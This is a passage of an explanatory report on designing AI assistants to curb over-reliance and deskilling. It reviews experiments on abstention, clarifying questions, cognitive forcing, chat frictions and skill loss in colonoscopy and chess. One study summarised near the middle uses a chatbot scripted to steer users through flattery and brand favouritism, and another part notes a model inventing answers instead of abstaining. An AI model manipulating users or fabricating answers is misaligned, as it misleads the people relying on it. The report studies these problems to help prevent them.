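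Abstention seems to have kept experts from losing interest in the advice. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 56.7% early on to 41.4% later in the group that always received advice, but rose from 60.6% to 67.2% in the abstention group. Wolczynski and colleagues think experts tire of comparing every recommendation with their own view. Experts in the abstention group did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about two percentage points of extra acceptance, far less than the 15-point difference in the table.

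An assistant that claims to speak only when it can help implies that whatever it says is reliable, so users might check its remaining mistakes less. The experiment did not test this risk, which is the main one, because all of its advice was sound and accepting more of it could do no harm. The assistant also abstained at random, to isolate people's reaction to silence. A real assistant would have to recognise its own weak answers, but the model in the film experiments nearly always invented an answer instead.

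### Asking questions first

An assistant often has too little information about its user to advise her well, as with the short messages in the financial advice simulation. The obvious remedy is to ask clarifying questions. In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested how these questions affect how people read the answer that follows.

Each participant worked through three decisions, each with three firm requirements listed in its description. Two of the three answers a participant received broke one of the requirements for that decision. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install it herself, then recommend a lock she could install but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so she could find the mistake without opening a source.

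| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions let the assistant match people's preferences, as a designer would want, so people had less reason to ask for changes. But people also accepted more answers that broke a requirement, and spent about a third less time reviewing. They felt the assistant understood them better, although their general trust in it was no higher.

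Among people who answered the assistant's questions, 60% accepted a flawed answer unchanged when a question had covered the part of the decision containing the mistake, compared with 43% when no question had covered it. They may have assumed, for example, that the assistant had dealt with installation because it had asked about it. The evidence that questions made people miss mistakes is weaker. People named the mistake in 30% of flawed answers after questions and 38% without them, but that difference could be due to chance.

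An assistant that asks questions could follow its answer with a list of the user's requirements and the fact relevant to each one. For example, the entry "Installed within a week: delivery takes 14 days" would make it hard to miss that the product would arrive too late. This kind of list is untested too, and it would fail if the assistant wrongly marked a requirement as met.

### Matching the option to the case

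If a designer can add only one of these features, evidence that people can check at a glance seems like the best choice, because it depends least on their willingness to look for it. People who never check may need an interface that makes them stop and think first.

| Option | When it helps |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Following it is much easier than solving the problem, and a mistake would show |
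| Separate assessments | Conflict between them really does signal an error, and the user knows this |
| Source | The relevant line is quick to find, and the user will look at it |
| Hedged wording | It appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong |
| Warning | It names the kind of question on which the assistant tends to fail |
| Abstention | The assistant's answer is likely to be worse than no answer, and the user can decide without it |
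| Clarifying questions | Good advice depends on facts only the user knows, and she still checks the answer against her requirements |

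## Choosing where to slow the user down

A line from the insurer's drug list doesn't help a user who accepts the advice without reading that line. A designer can make this harder to do by adding a small obstacle before the user can accept, such as a question to answer or a wait of a few seconds. Designers call this friction, and researchers also call it cognitive forcing when its purpose is to make someone think before accepting advice. Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on the first diagnosis that fits.

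Every step that the user is forced to take uses up some of the time and attention the assistant was meant to save. If the steps make the retiree do all the work she would have done alone, she may as well do without the assistant.

### Five kinds of friction

| Form | What the user does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Gives her own answer, then sees the advice | She types anything to get past the step |
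| Advice on request | Clicks to see the advice | She always clicks, or never clicks when she is confident and wrong |
| Forced delay | Waits for the advice to appear | She looks at something else |
| Partial answer | Works out the part that the assistant leaves out | The missing part was what she needed for checking |
| Objection | Says why the advice might be wrong | She writes the same objection every time, or talks herself out of good advice |

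Answering first takes the most effort because the user has to solve the problem herself, but it also gives her something to compare the advice with. The retiree can't choose among 39 plans without advice, but once the assistant has narrowed them to four, she could pick a favourite before it recommends one.

Giving advice only on request is less burdensome, but it depends on people knowing when they need help. The clinicians in Nairobi asked for advice in fewer than half of their consultations. In the film experiments, making people ask for advice did little to keep them willing to say "I don't know".

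A delay costs the user no effort, only time. It can help if she starts on the problem while she waits.

Sander de Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). They asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one, or none. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), people followed wrong answers less often with a partial solution than with no explanation, and least often with a complete one. This fits the maze experiments, in which a complete route was easy to trace. Hiding half of the route makes the user think harder, but it also removes some of what she would check.

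Asking the user to object to an answer targets the assistant's mistakes most directly. But a user who has to object to every answer may also find reasons to reject correct ones.

### The first experiment on AI advice

Most later work builds on an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In it, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options, so guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

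A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised in photographs of meals and suggested replacements. In a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a harmless ingredient. Anyone who looked closely at the photograph could notice that the main source of carbohydrate was missing from the list.

The researchers compared six conditions:

- No AI: participants saw only the photograph.
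- Explanation: the suggestions appeared at once, with estimates of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour.
- Uncertainty: participants also saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure.
- On demand: the suggestions and explanation appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- Update: participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestions and could change their minds.
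- Wait: participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestions appeared.

The last three are forms of cognitive forcing. The message in the "wait" condition was untrue, because the researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance. A company that slows its product this way should tell customers the real reason.

Each participant used two designs, with 12 scored meals per design. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

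| | No AI | Plain advice (explanation or uncertainty) | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but it recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. People with no AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong.

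Forcing didn't improve overall scores. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with plain advice and 67% with forcing. A gap that small could be chance, but it would explain the result, because forcing would have led people to reject more bad advice but also nearly as much additional good advice. Even with forcing, people scored well below the 75% they would have scored by always following the AI.

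The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first is better than clicking a button or waiting.

### Who benefited and who complained

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than plain advice. On average, they also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less willing to use them again, though those differences could be due to chance. The pattern across individuals was clearer: the more participants liked and trusted the system they had used, the worse they did when it was wrong.

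Buçinca and colleagues conclude that designs that protect people from mistakes tend to be the ones they like least. Some of that pattern may have a simpler cause, which is that people inclined to trust AI will rate it highly and follow its mistakes whatever the design.

The researchers then split participants into two halves by their need for cognition, which they measured with four questions.

| | High need, plain advice | High need, forcing | Low need, plain advice | Low need, forcing |
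|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Found the right ingredient despite wrong advice | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

People high in need for cognition improved on all three measures of performance. For the others, only the improvement in finding the ingredient was too large to put down to chance. (They followed wrong advice less often to begin with, but mainly because they made more mistakes of their own.)

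This does not establish that forcing most helps the people who already do best, though it raises that worry. Both groups became much better at finding the ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points. A significant result in one group but not the other does not show that the first gained more.

People high in need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs less than plain advice, while the others rated the two about the same. A company that drops a forcing step because of complaints may therefore be responding to the users the step helps most.

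### Questions about an AI's plan

Assistants that take on longer jobs often show the user a plan before the finished work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps for such plans. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising council meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, for example a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

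Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, with multiple-choice options to help. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and people who asked "what if" accepted the most. No other two groups differed reliably in over-reliance. Neither prompt clearly reduced over-reliance more than the "Proceed" button did, although Ghosh and colleagues present the assumptions prompt as the most effective. People found doing both exercises the most helpful, but this didn't reliably reduce over-reliance either.

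An appendix seems to contradict the main result. Its analysis, which adjusts for the task and for differences between people, puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the group that clicked "Proceed". It also shows people as more accurate on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, which is again the reverse of the main results. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted mistakes as correct answers. If so, the assumptions prompt did better than no prompt; otherwise, it did harm. Until the researchers settle this, the experiment is a poor basis for choosing either prompt.

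Interviews with 12 other people give a better idea of what the prompts can do. Some had skipped the plan and read only the draft, and the prompts sent them back to the plan and often to the source documents. One person said the "what if" question "interrupted my thought process".

Ghosh and colleagues also say the 2021 experiment showed that it helps to ask people why an AI might be wrong. None of the designs in that experiment included this question, so there is little direct evidence that asking it helps.

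### Slower than no chatbot at all

In August 2026, Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, reported on frictions added to each exchange of a chat. Their 24 participants wrote short texts on general topics, once alone, once with an ordinary chatbot, and once with each of six altered versions:

- The user had to write at least 20 words, and the reply was at most about half as long as her prompt.
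- The user had to draft a response of her own before the chatbot replied.
- The reply stayed blurred unless she held down four keys, which took both hands.
- The reply disappeared after 15 seconds, and she had to uncover it again.
- The chatbot gave one sentence at a time.
- The chatbot only asked questions.

All six versions with friction increased people's workload and writing time compared with the ordinary chatbot, but they also made people feel that the text was more their own. Writing with the ordinary chatbot took 3.15 minutes on average, and the 20-word rule more than doubled that. All six versions also took longer on average than writing with no chatbot, so the friction added more time than the chatbot saved.

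The extra effort generally helped people remember what they had written. On a recall test scored from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.38 for texts written with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 with the one that only asked questions, and 0.88 for texts they wrote alone. Drafting a response first was the only friction that didn't reliably improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that once people had contributed an idea, they could still take finished text from the chatbot without engaging with it. If so, making people answer first does not ensure that they read the text the chatbot then gives them.

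The study did not measure whether people followed wrong advice, so it can't show that any of these frictions reduces over-reliance. It does show that people can get around a step they dislike, in which case the step takes up their time without making them think. One participant reached 20 words by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text that the chatbot had written earlier.

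The same step could also help one person and obstruct another. One participant had already decided what to argue and wanted supporting evidence, so was frustrated to get more questions. Another found the questions useful for working out what to say.

A designer can avoid workarounds by informing users instead of blocking them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) presents a tool that shows writers how closely their text matches the AI's suggestion. Only four people tried it, so the approach still needs testing.

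### What the user sees first

The order in which people see evidence and advice can matter even without a forced step. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment on the AI summaries that Amazon places above customer reviews. Its 278 participants rated four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, from the seller's description. Half then saw an AI summary followed by individual reviews, and half saw the reviews first. Participants rated each product again after each stage. The researchers varied whether the summary and the reviews were positive or negative.

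The summary had more influence when people saw it before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether people saw them first or second. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summary had affected them.

The summary influenced people even though they had all rated the product first, but they had based that rating on very little. Reading the reviews first weakened the summary's influence, which suggests that an answer-first step will protect people better if they have already looked at some evidence. The experiment did not test this directly, because every group gave a first rating. For the retiree, it would mean reading the key facts about her last four plans before picking a favourite.

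Early influence is not always bad. The doctors who saw GPT-4's opinion before answering did at least as well as those who saw it second, because the model was better than they were. Showing advice early makes sense when the assistant is clearly better than the user and its mistakes would do little harm. When a mistake would be serious and the user could catch it, she should see the evidence before the advice.

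### When forcing has nothing to find

Cognitive forcing sometimes fails. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which 373 people received AI recommendations while judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Their own experiment tested a program that watches a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a brand. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to steer them. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, not reliably different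 from either of the other two. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand did not reliably help.

The contrast with the meals experiment suggests that forcing needs evidence people can use to spot the AI's mistakes. In that experiment, the evidence was on the screen and ordinary people could interpret it, so someone who looked again had a fair chance of seeing the ingredient that the AI had missed. Nobody can see in a psychiatric file whether a patient will be violent next year, so more thought will turn up little that contradicts the AI. This explanation is a guess, but it also fits the warnings, which showed people where to look, while the written response added work but no information.

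Before building anything, a designer can test how well users answer, on their own, the questions that the assistant gets wrong. In the meals experiment, people scored 49% on such questions, when guessing would have given them about 10%. If users do no better than guessing, they lack the knowledge that a forcing step would make them use, and it would be better to give them evidence.

The step should then direct people to that evidence. During a 30-second wait, the retiree may find the mistake if the insurer's directory is open at her cardiologist's name, but she gains nothing from a blank screen.

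### The price of an avoided error

A made-up example shows how much time such a step takes. Suppose the insurance counsellor now gets 50 pieces of advice a day from a more accurate assistant, and two of them (4%) are wrong. She follows wrong advice 80% of the time. A 30-second step before each acceptance cuts this to 60%.

Minutes per error avoided = minutes spent on the step ÷ (wrong answers × drop in the share followed)

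The step takes 25 minutes a day and prevents 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 errors, or about 62 minutes per error prevented. Now suppose the assistant can rank its answers by confidence, and the ten least certain contain three quarters of the errors.

| Where the step appears | Minutes a day | Wrong answers covered | Errors avoided a day | Minutes per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 answers | 25 | 2 | 0.4 | 62 |
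| The 10 least certain | 5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 17 |
| The other 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 200 |

Limiting the step to ten answers keeps three quarters of the benefit and takes a fifth of the time. Extending it to the rest would help her avoid one more error every ten days, but would take an extra 200 minutes over those ten days (last row).

Those 200 minutes may still be worthwhile, since a $600 mistake was equivalent to 30 hours in the earlier example. If time were the only drawback, a counsellor whose errors were that serious should use the step every time.

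The more serious drawback may be that the step leads her to reject good advice. If it made her reject even 1% more of the assistant's 48 right answers a day, she would add 0.48 errors and avoid only 0.4. If the step applied only to the ten least certain answers, which include 8.5 right ones, she could reject up to 3.5% more of the right ones before losing the benefit. In the meals experiment, accuracy when the AI was right fell by about five points, if the drop was real. A step that makes people doubt every answer is harder to justify when the assistant is more accurate.

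The saving also depends on whether the assistant's confidence is lower for the answers it gets wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the ten answers would contain only a fifth of the errors, and avoiding each error would take 62 minutes again. An office should therefore check that mistakes are concentrated in the low-confidence answers before it relies on the ranking. Buçinca and colleagues likewise recommend saving the most effective forcing for the small share of decisions where it is likely to change the outcome. They would choose those decisions partly by the AI's uncertainty and partly by the user's motivation to think.

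### Approving by habit

The example assumes that the step works as well in its hundredth week as in its first. The experiments were too short to test that. Participants saw a forcing design on a dozen meals or five writing tasks, while the counsellor would see it 50 times a day.

Research on computer security warnings suggests that the effect is likely to fade. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that people notice a warning less as it repeats, although changing its appearance can slow the decline. People are also more likely to disregard a message that interrupts a task than one that arrives at a quieter moment. If habit reduced the effect of the counsellor's step from 20 percentage points to five, she would still spend 25 minutes a day on it, or 250 minutes for each error avoided.

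The problem is worst with assistants that act on the user's behalf, because many of them ask permission before each action. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, approved 93% of these requests. Users seem to approve out of habit, but an acceptance rate doesn't show how often people approve something they should have refused.

Other figures Anthropic published in 2026 show more directly that people stop reviewing each action. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the work. That may be sensible for a programmer who can undo a bad change, but not for someone whose enrolment is binding.

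Suppose the retiree's assistant asks permission to open each of 12 plan pages and then to submit her enrolment. By the thirteenth prompt, the only one that matters, she will probably be clicking without reading. The assistant could open the pages without asking, since she loses nothing if it opens the wrong one. Before it submits the form, it could show her the directory entry for her cardiologist and have her type the name of the plan. Nobody has tested this design, but it interrupts her only where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

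An organisation can test whether its staff still read the confirmation prompts by occasionally planting bad requests in a training copy of the system. If the share of bad requests that staff approve rises from month to month, they are approving requests out of habit.

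## Choosing a form of help that preserves skill

An insurance counsellor whose assistant names the tier of every drug may get fewer right on her own a year later. Researchers call this deskilling. It can happen even if every answer she accepted was correct, so her over-reliance rate would not reveal it. She needs the skill when the assistant is unavailable, and also when she is using it, because the same knowledge helps her notice its mistakes.

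### Colonoscopies before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box on the screen around anything that resembles one. Clinics judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with fewer cancers later.

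Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

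| Period | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). If using AI caused the fall, then in about one of every 17 patients examined without it, doctors were missing adenomas they would once have found.

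Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 of these examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have been healthier, and the doctors may have been more hurried. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result, but the age adjustment only distinguished patients over 60 from the rest, and the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of patients.

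The clinics with the highest initial rates also saw the largest falls, which often happens when an ordinary period follows an unusually good one. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

Lost skill alone does not easily explain the result for days with AI. In randomised trials, AI raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points, but doctors in Poland did no better with AI than they had done without it a few months earlier. A busier schedule or healthier patients would lower the rate on days with and without AI, which fits the figures well. Lost skill could fit them only if doctors had become less watchful even when the AI was on.

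The change may also have been in the doctors' habits. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubts that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He suggests that they may have started working differently. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled less over the picture when AI was marking polyps, which supports this idea. The distinction matters because a doctor can probably drop a bad habit faster than she can relearn a skill.

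### Studies that take the AI away

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), came closer to a direct test. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

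| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the true change could plausibly range from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. They also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. If they mostly ignored it, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

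The AI's effect on the less experienced doctors is harder to judge, because about 17 months passed between their first and last phases. One might expect doctors who are still learning to improve in that time, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they had not clearly improved. They may have stopped improving anyway, or the AI may have held them back.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any lapse in attention might therefore disappear, as a habit would, once doctors stop using AI altogether.

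Two other studies are evidence against deskilling. Okumura and colleagues followed Japanese doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without AI held steady. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this result reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over three years whatever tools they use. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. The study covered only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

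Randomised experiments outside medicine give clearer results, although they concern learning a skill, not losing one. In a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the version with hints raised them by 127%. When all the pupils then took an exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had received hints scored about the same as those who had practised without AI, so the hints prevented the harm but did not improve learning.

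Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect among adults in 2026. They asked 52 programmers to complete a task with an unfamiliar software library, then tested them on it without AI. Those who had used an AI assistant for the task scored 50% on the test, compared with 67% for the rest. They also hadn't finished the task reliably faster. Among the AI users, people who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score higher than people who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning.

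The 2025 preprint *Your Brain on ChatGPT* is better known but weaker. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used EEG (electrodes on the scalp) to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. As Zhou notes, the ChatGPT users showed the least neural engagement. But one would expect that while a machine does the writing, and less activity does not show that anyone lost an ability. Only 18 people returned for the session in which ChatGPT users had to write without it, far too few to support a claim about lasting effects on the brain.

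### Marking the moment or giving the move

An assistant that only tells people when to concentrate might weaken their skills less than one that gives answers. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two kinds of help in chess, where software is far better than any human and can measure how good each move is. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, the software showed players the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal), in others it only marked those moments as important (an attention signal), and in others it gave no help.

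| | Action signal | Attention signal |
|---|---|---|
| The move at that moment | Improved most | Improved less |
| Later moves without help | More mistakes, and slower play | Stronger play |
| Whole game | Better than no help | Better than no help |

Experts got more than 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone. Novices got less, presumably because knowing that a position is critical doesn't help a player who can't work out what to do. Cognitive forcing has the same limitation when users don't know enough to find a mistake.

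Poulidis and colleagues think that action signals interrupt players' thinking and reduce their effort, which leaves them in "uncharted waters" when the help stops. Players may also struggle because following the engine led them to a position that they would never have chosen and do not understand. The decline happened within a single game, so the experiment shows that good advice can make the next decisions harder, but not that players lost any lasting skill.

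If unfamiliar positions are the cause, better advice might help. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) proposes recommending a move that the player can follow up. A chess engine normally rates a move by assuming perfect play afterwards. The paper proposes rating it instead by the expected result if this player makes the move and then plays as she usually does.

Suppose that, with perfect play, one move wins 90% of the time and a simpler one wins 80%. This player would win only 50% of the time after the first and 65% after the second. The engine would recommend the first move, but she would do better with the second. The paper's analysis shows that recommending the move that gives the player her own best chance of winning is the best rule when the software can step in only once. Its tests use simulated players modelled on large numbers of online games, so the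 effect on real players is still unknown.

Likewise, the plan with the lowest expected cost may require the retiree to get several treatments approved in advance. If she is likely to forget to do this, a slightly more expensive plan without that rule would suit her better.

### Commenting on the user's own reasoning

An assistant can also leave the whole first attempt to the user. The investment experiment described earlier, from *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested two assistants. RecommendAI recommended funds, while ExtendAI commented on people's own plans. The 21 participants used both to build a portfolio from 31 funds for a cautious 40-year-old who wanted to invest for about ten years.

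ExtendAI inserted its comments in bold into the participant's own text, next to the reasoning each comment addressed. RecommendAI listed funds that suited her current portfolio, and she judged each suggestion herself.

ExtendAI led to slightly better portfolios but took more mental effort. Zhang and Reicherts report that participants worried less about whether to trust its feedback, because they could relate it to their own thoughts. Some found that writing the plan down helped even before they received feedback. With RecommendAI, participants tended to blame the AI for results they disliked.

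Once people had written a full plan, they had often settled on it and found it hard to take in comments that suggested something different. But a recommendation at the start can fix their attention on the AI's idea. Zhang and Reicherts suggest offering help in between, when someone has a rough idea but is still weighing it up. The retiree could tell the assistant which two plans she is leaning towards and what bothers her about each, without writing a full justification.

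People using ExtendAI still practise forming a judgement, which is a good reason to expect it to preserve skill. The experiment did not test this, since nobody had to build a portfolio alone afterwards. With 21 participants, even the difference in the portfolios is only suggestive. The best evidence against relying on recommendations alone comes from another of the group's experiments, in which people became more over-reliant as they repeatedly used an AI that gave recommendations, even in short sessions spread over a longer period.

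### Letting software choose the kind of help

No single form of help suits everyone at every moment. Buçinca and colleagues, who ran the meals experiment, therefore built a system that chooses the form of help for each decision. It uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from feedback which actions lead to the best results. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes its parts:

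- The state is what the system knows at that moment: the person's estimated skill at the task, her need for cognition, and how confident the AI is in its answer.
- The actions are the kinds of help it can give, such as a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer at all.
- The reward is the result that the system tries to maximise, either correct decisions now or what the person learns about the task.

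The choice of reward can change the help a person gets. In a made-up example, a counsellor has to name a drug's tier, and an assistant can give her either the answer or a clue.

| Help | Right today | Right next time, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 95% | 70% |
| Clue | 85% | 76% |

A system rewarded for accuracy today would give the answer, and one rewarded for learning would give the clue. With the clue, she loses 10 points today but gains 6 points each time she later faces a similar drug alone. The clue is therefore better if she will face such drugs alone at least twice. If she will always have the assistant, the answer is better, unless she needs the knowledge to check the assistant's answers.

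Buçinca and colleagues tested their system in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. Participants took a skill test and answered questions about their need for cognition, then chose suitable exercise, such as Pilates or weightlifting, for fictitious patients. In both experiments, people whose help was optimised for accuracy made significantly better decisions than people who always got a recommendation and an explanation. In many cases, the person and the AI together did better than either alone, a result the clinical trials did not clearly show for doctors.

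Learning was harder to improve. In a 2024 preprint on the same two experiments, the researchers report that people whose help was optimised for learning showed significant gains only some of the time. This form of help has been shown to improve immediate decisions on one task, but it is a promising but unreliable way to build skill. It also requires data from many earlier decisions with known answers, which a large insurer might have but a small advice office would not.

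### Adjusting to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) adapted help to the user's trust in the AI, which changes from one decision to the next. Their participants were graduates answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

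Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers tried giving reasons for the AI's answer only when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong only when trust was above 8. The supporting reasons reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13% to 31%, and the opposing reasons reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10% to 23%. Showing the same kind of reasons regardless of trust generally helped less, and always showing supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate.

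A pause also reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. When trust was above 8, people answering science questions had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice before giving a final answer. A 10-second message that the AI was "thinking", shown before the advice when trust was low, did not help. That seems reasonable, because only the pause gave people something to think about, namely the question, their own answer and the AI's.

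These experiments had only 20 or 30 people in each group. The help may also have changed people's trust, so the high-trust moments in one group may not match those in another. The largest practical obstacle is that the system needs a measure of the user's trust. The researchers could not estimate trust well from people's behaviour, and few users would want to rate their trust after every answer.

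The experiments measured reliance but did not test whether people could do the task better alone afterwards. However, a counsellor who stops to compare the AI's answer with her own is at least practising the skill.

### Which part of the skill remains

The box that the colonoscopy software draws is an attention signal. It shows doctors where to look, and they decide what is there. But finding polyps is largely a matter of looking, so the software does the task that doctors might lose the skill to do. Attention signals therefore preserve a skill only if noticing is not the main part of it.

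A designer therefore has to decide which part of the task people should keep practising. For the counsellor, the choices might look like this:

| Form of help | What she sees | What she still practises |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The drug's tier | Very little, unless she checks |
| Attention signal | A mark beside drugs that need care | Finding the tier, but not spotting doubtful cases |
| Clue | A note that the insurer moved several heart drugs in January | Working out the tier from what she knows |
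| Comment on her reasoning | Feedback on the tier she proposed and why | Making and defending a first judgement |

A new counsellor could start with clues and comments, because she still has to learn the work. An experienced one could get attention signals on most drugs and full answers on drugs she will never need to know about.

### Checking for lost skill

None of these forms guarantees that people keep a skill, so an organisation needs to test whether they do. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation. It does not state how large a drop in performance should cause concern.

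Whether tests can detect a loss of skill depends on how many cases the organisation tests. The Hospitalist quotes a doctor who estimates that his detection rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in a dataset as small as the Polish one. Suppose counsellors normally get 70% of drug tiers right unaided, and their office compares each round of tests with a round of the same size from before launch.

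| Unaided cases in each round | Fall that chance alone would reach about once in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| 20 | 24 points |
| 50 | 15 points |
| 200 | 8 points |
| 800 | 4 points |

Twenty cases therefore reveal almost nothing about one counsellor, but ten counsellors with 20 cases each give the office a usable figure for the group. The routine could work as follows:

1. Before launch, each counsellor does 20 cases without the assistant, drawn at random from a large pool with known answers.
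2. Every three months, each does 20 new cases from the same pool, again without it. The office updates the answers whenever insurers change their lists.
3. The office states in advance that a fall of 8 points for the group will trigger a second round within a month.
4. If the second round confirms the fall, counsellors work without the assistant for two weeks and take the test again.

The last step helps distinguish habit from lost skill. If scores recover within two weeks, regular days without the assistant may be enough. If they don't, counsellors need training, and the office should replace some of the assistant's answers with clues or attention signals.

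This routine would miss some real losses. If the counsellors' true score fell from 70% to 60%, a single round would trigger the alarm only about two times in three. The routine could also lead an office to attribute a decline to the assistant when something else caused it, as may have happened in the Polish study. An office that introduces the assistant in stages can check for this by giving the same tests to staff who do not have it yet. If both groups get worse, the assistant is probably not the cause.

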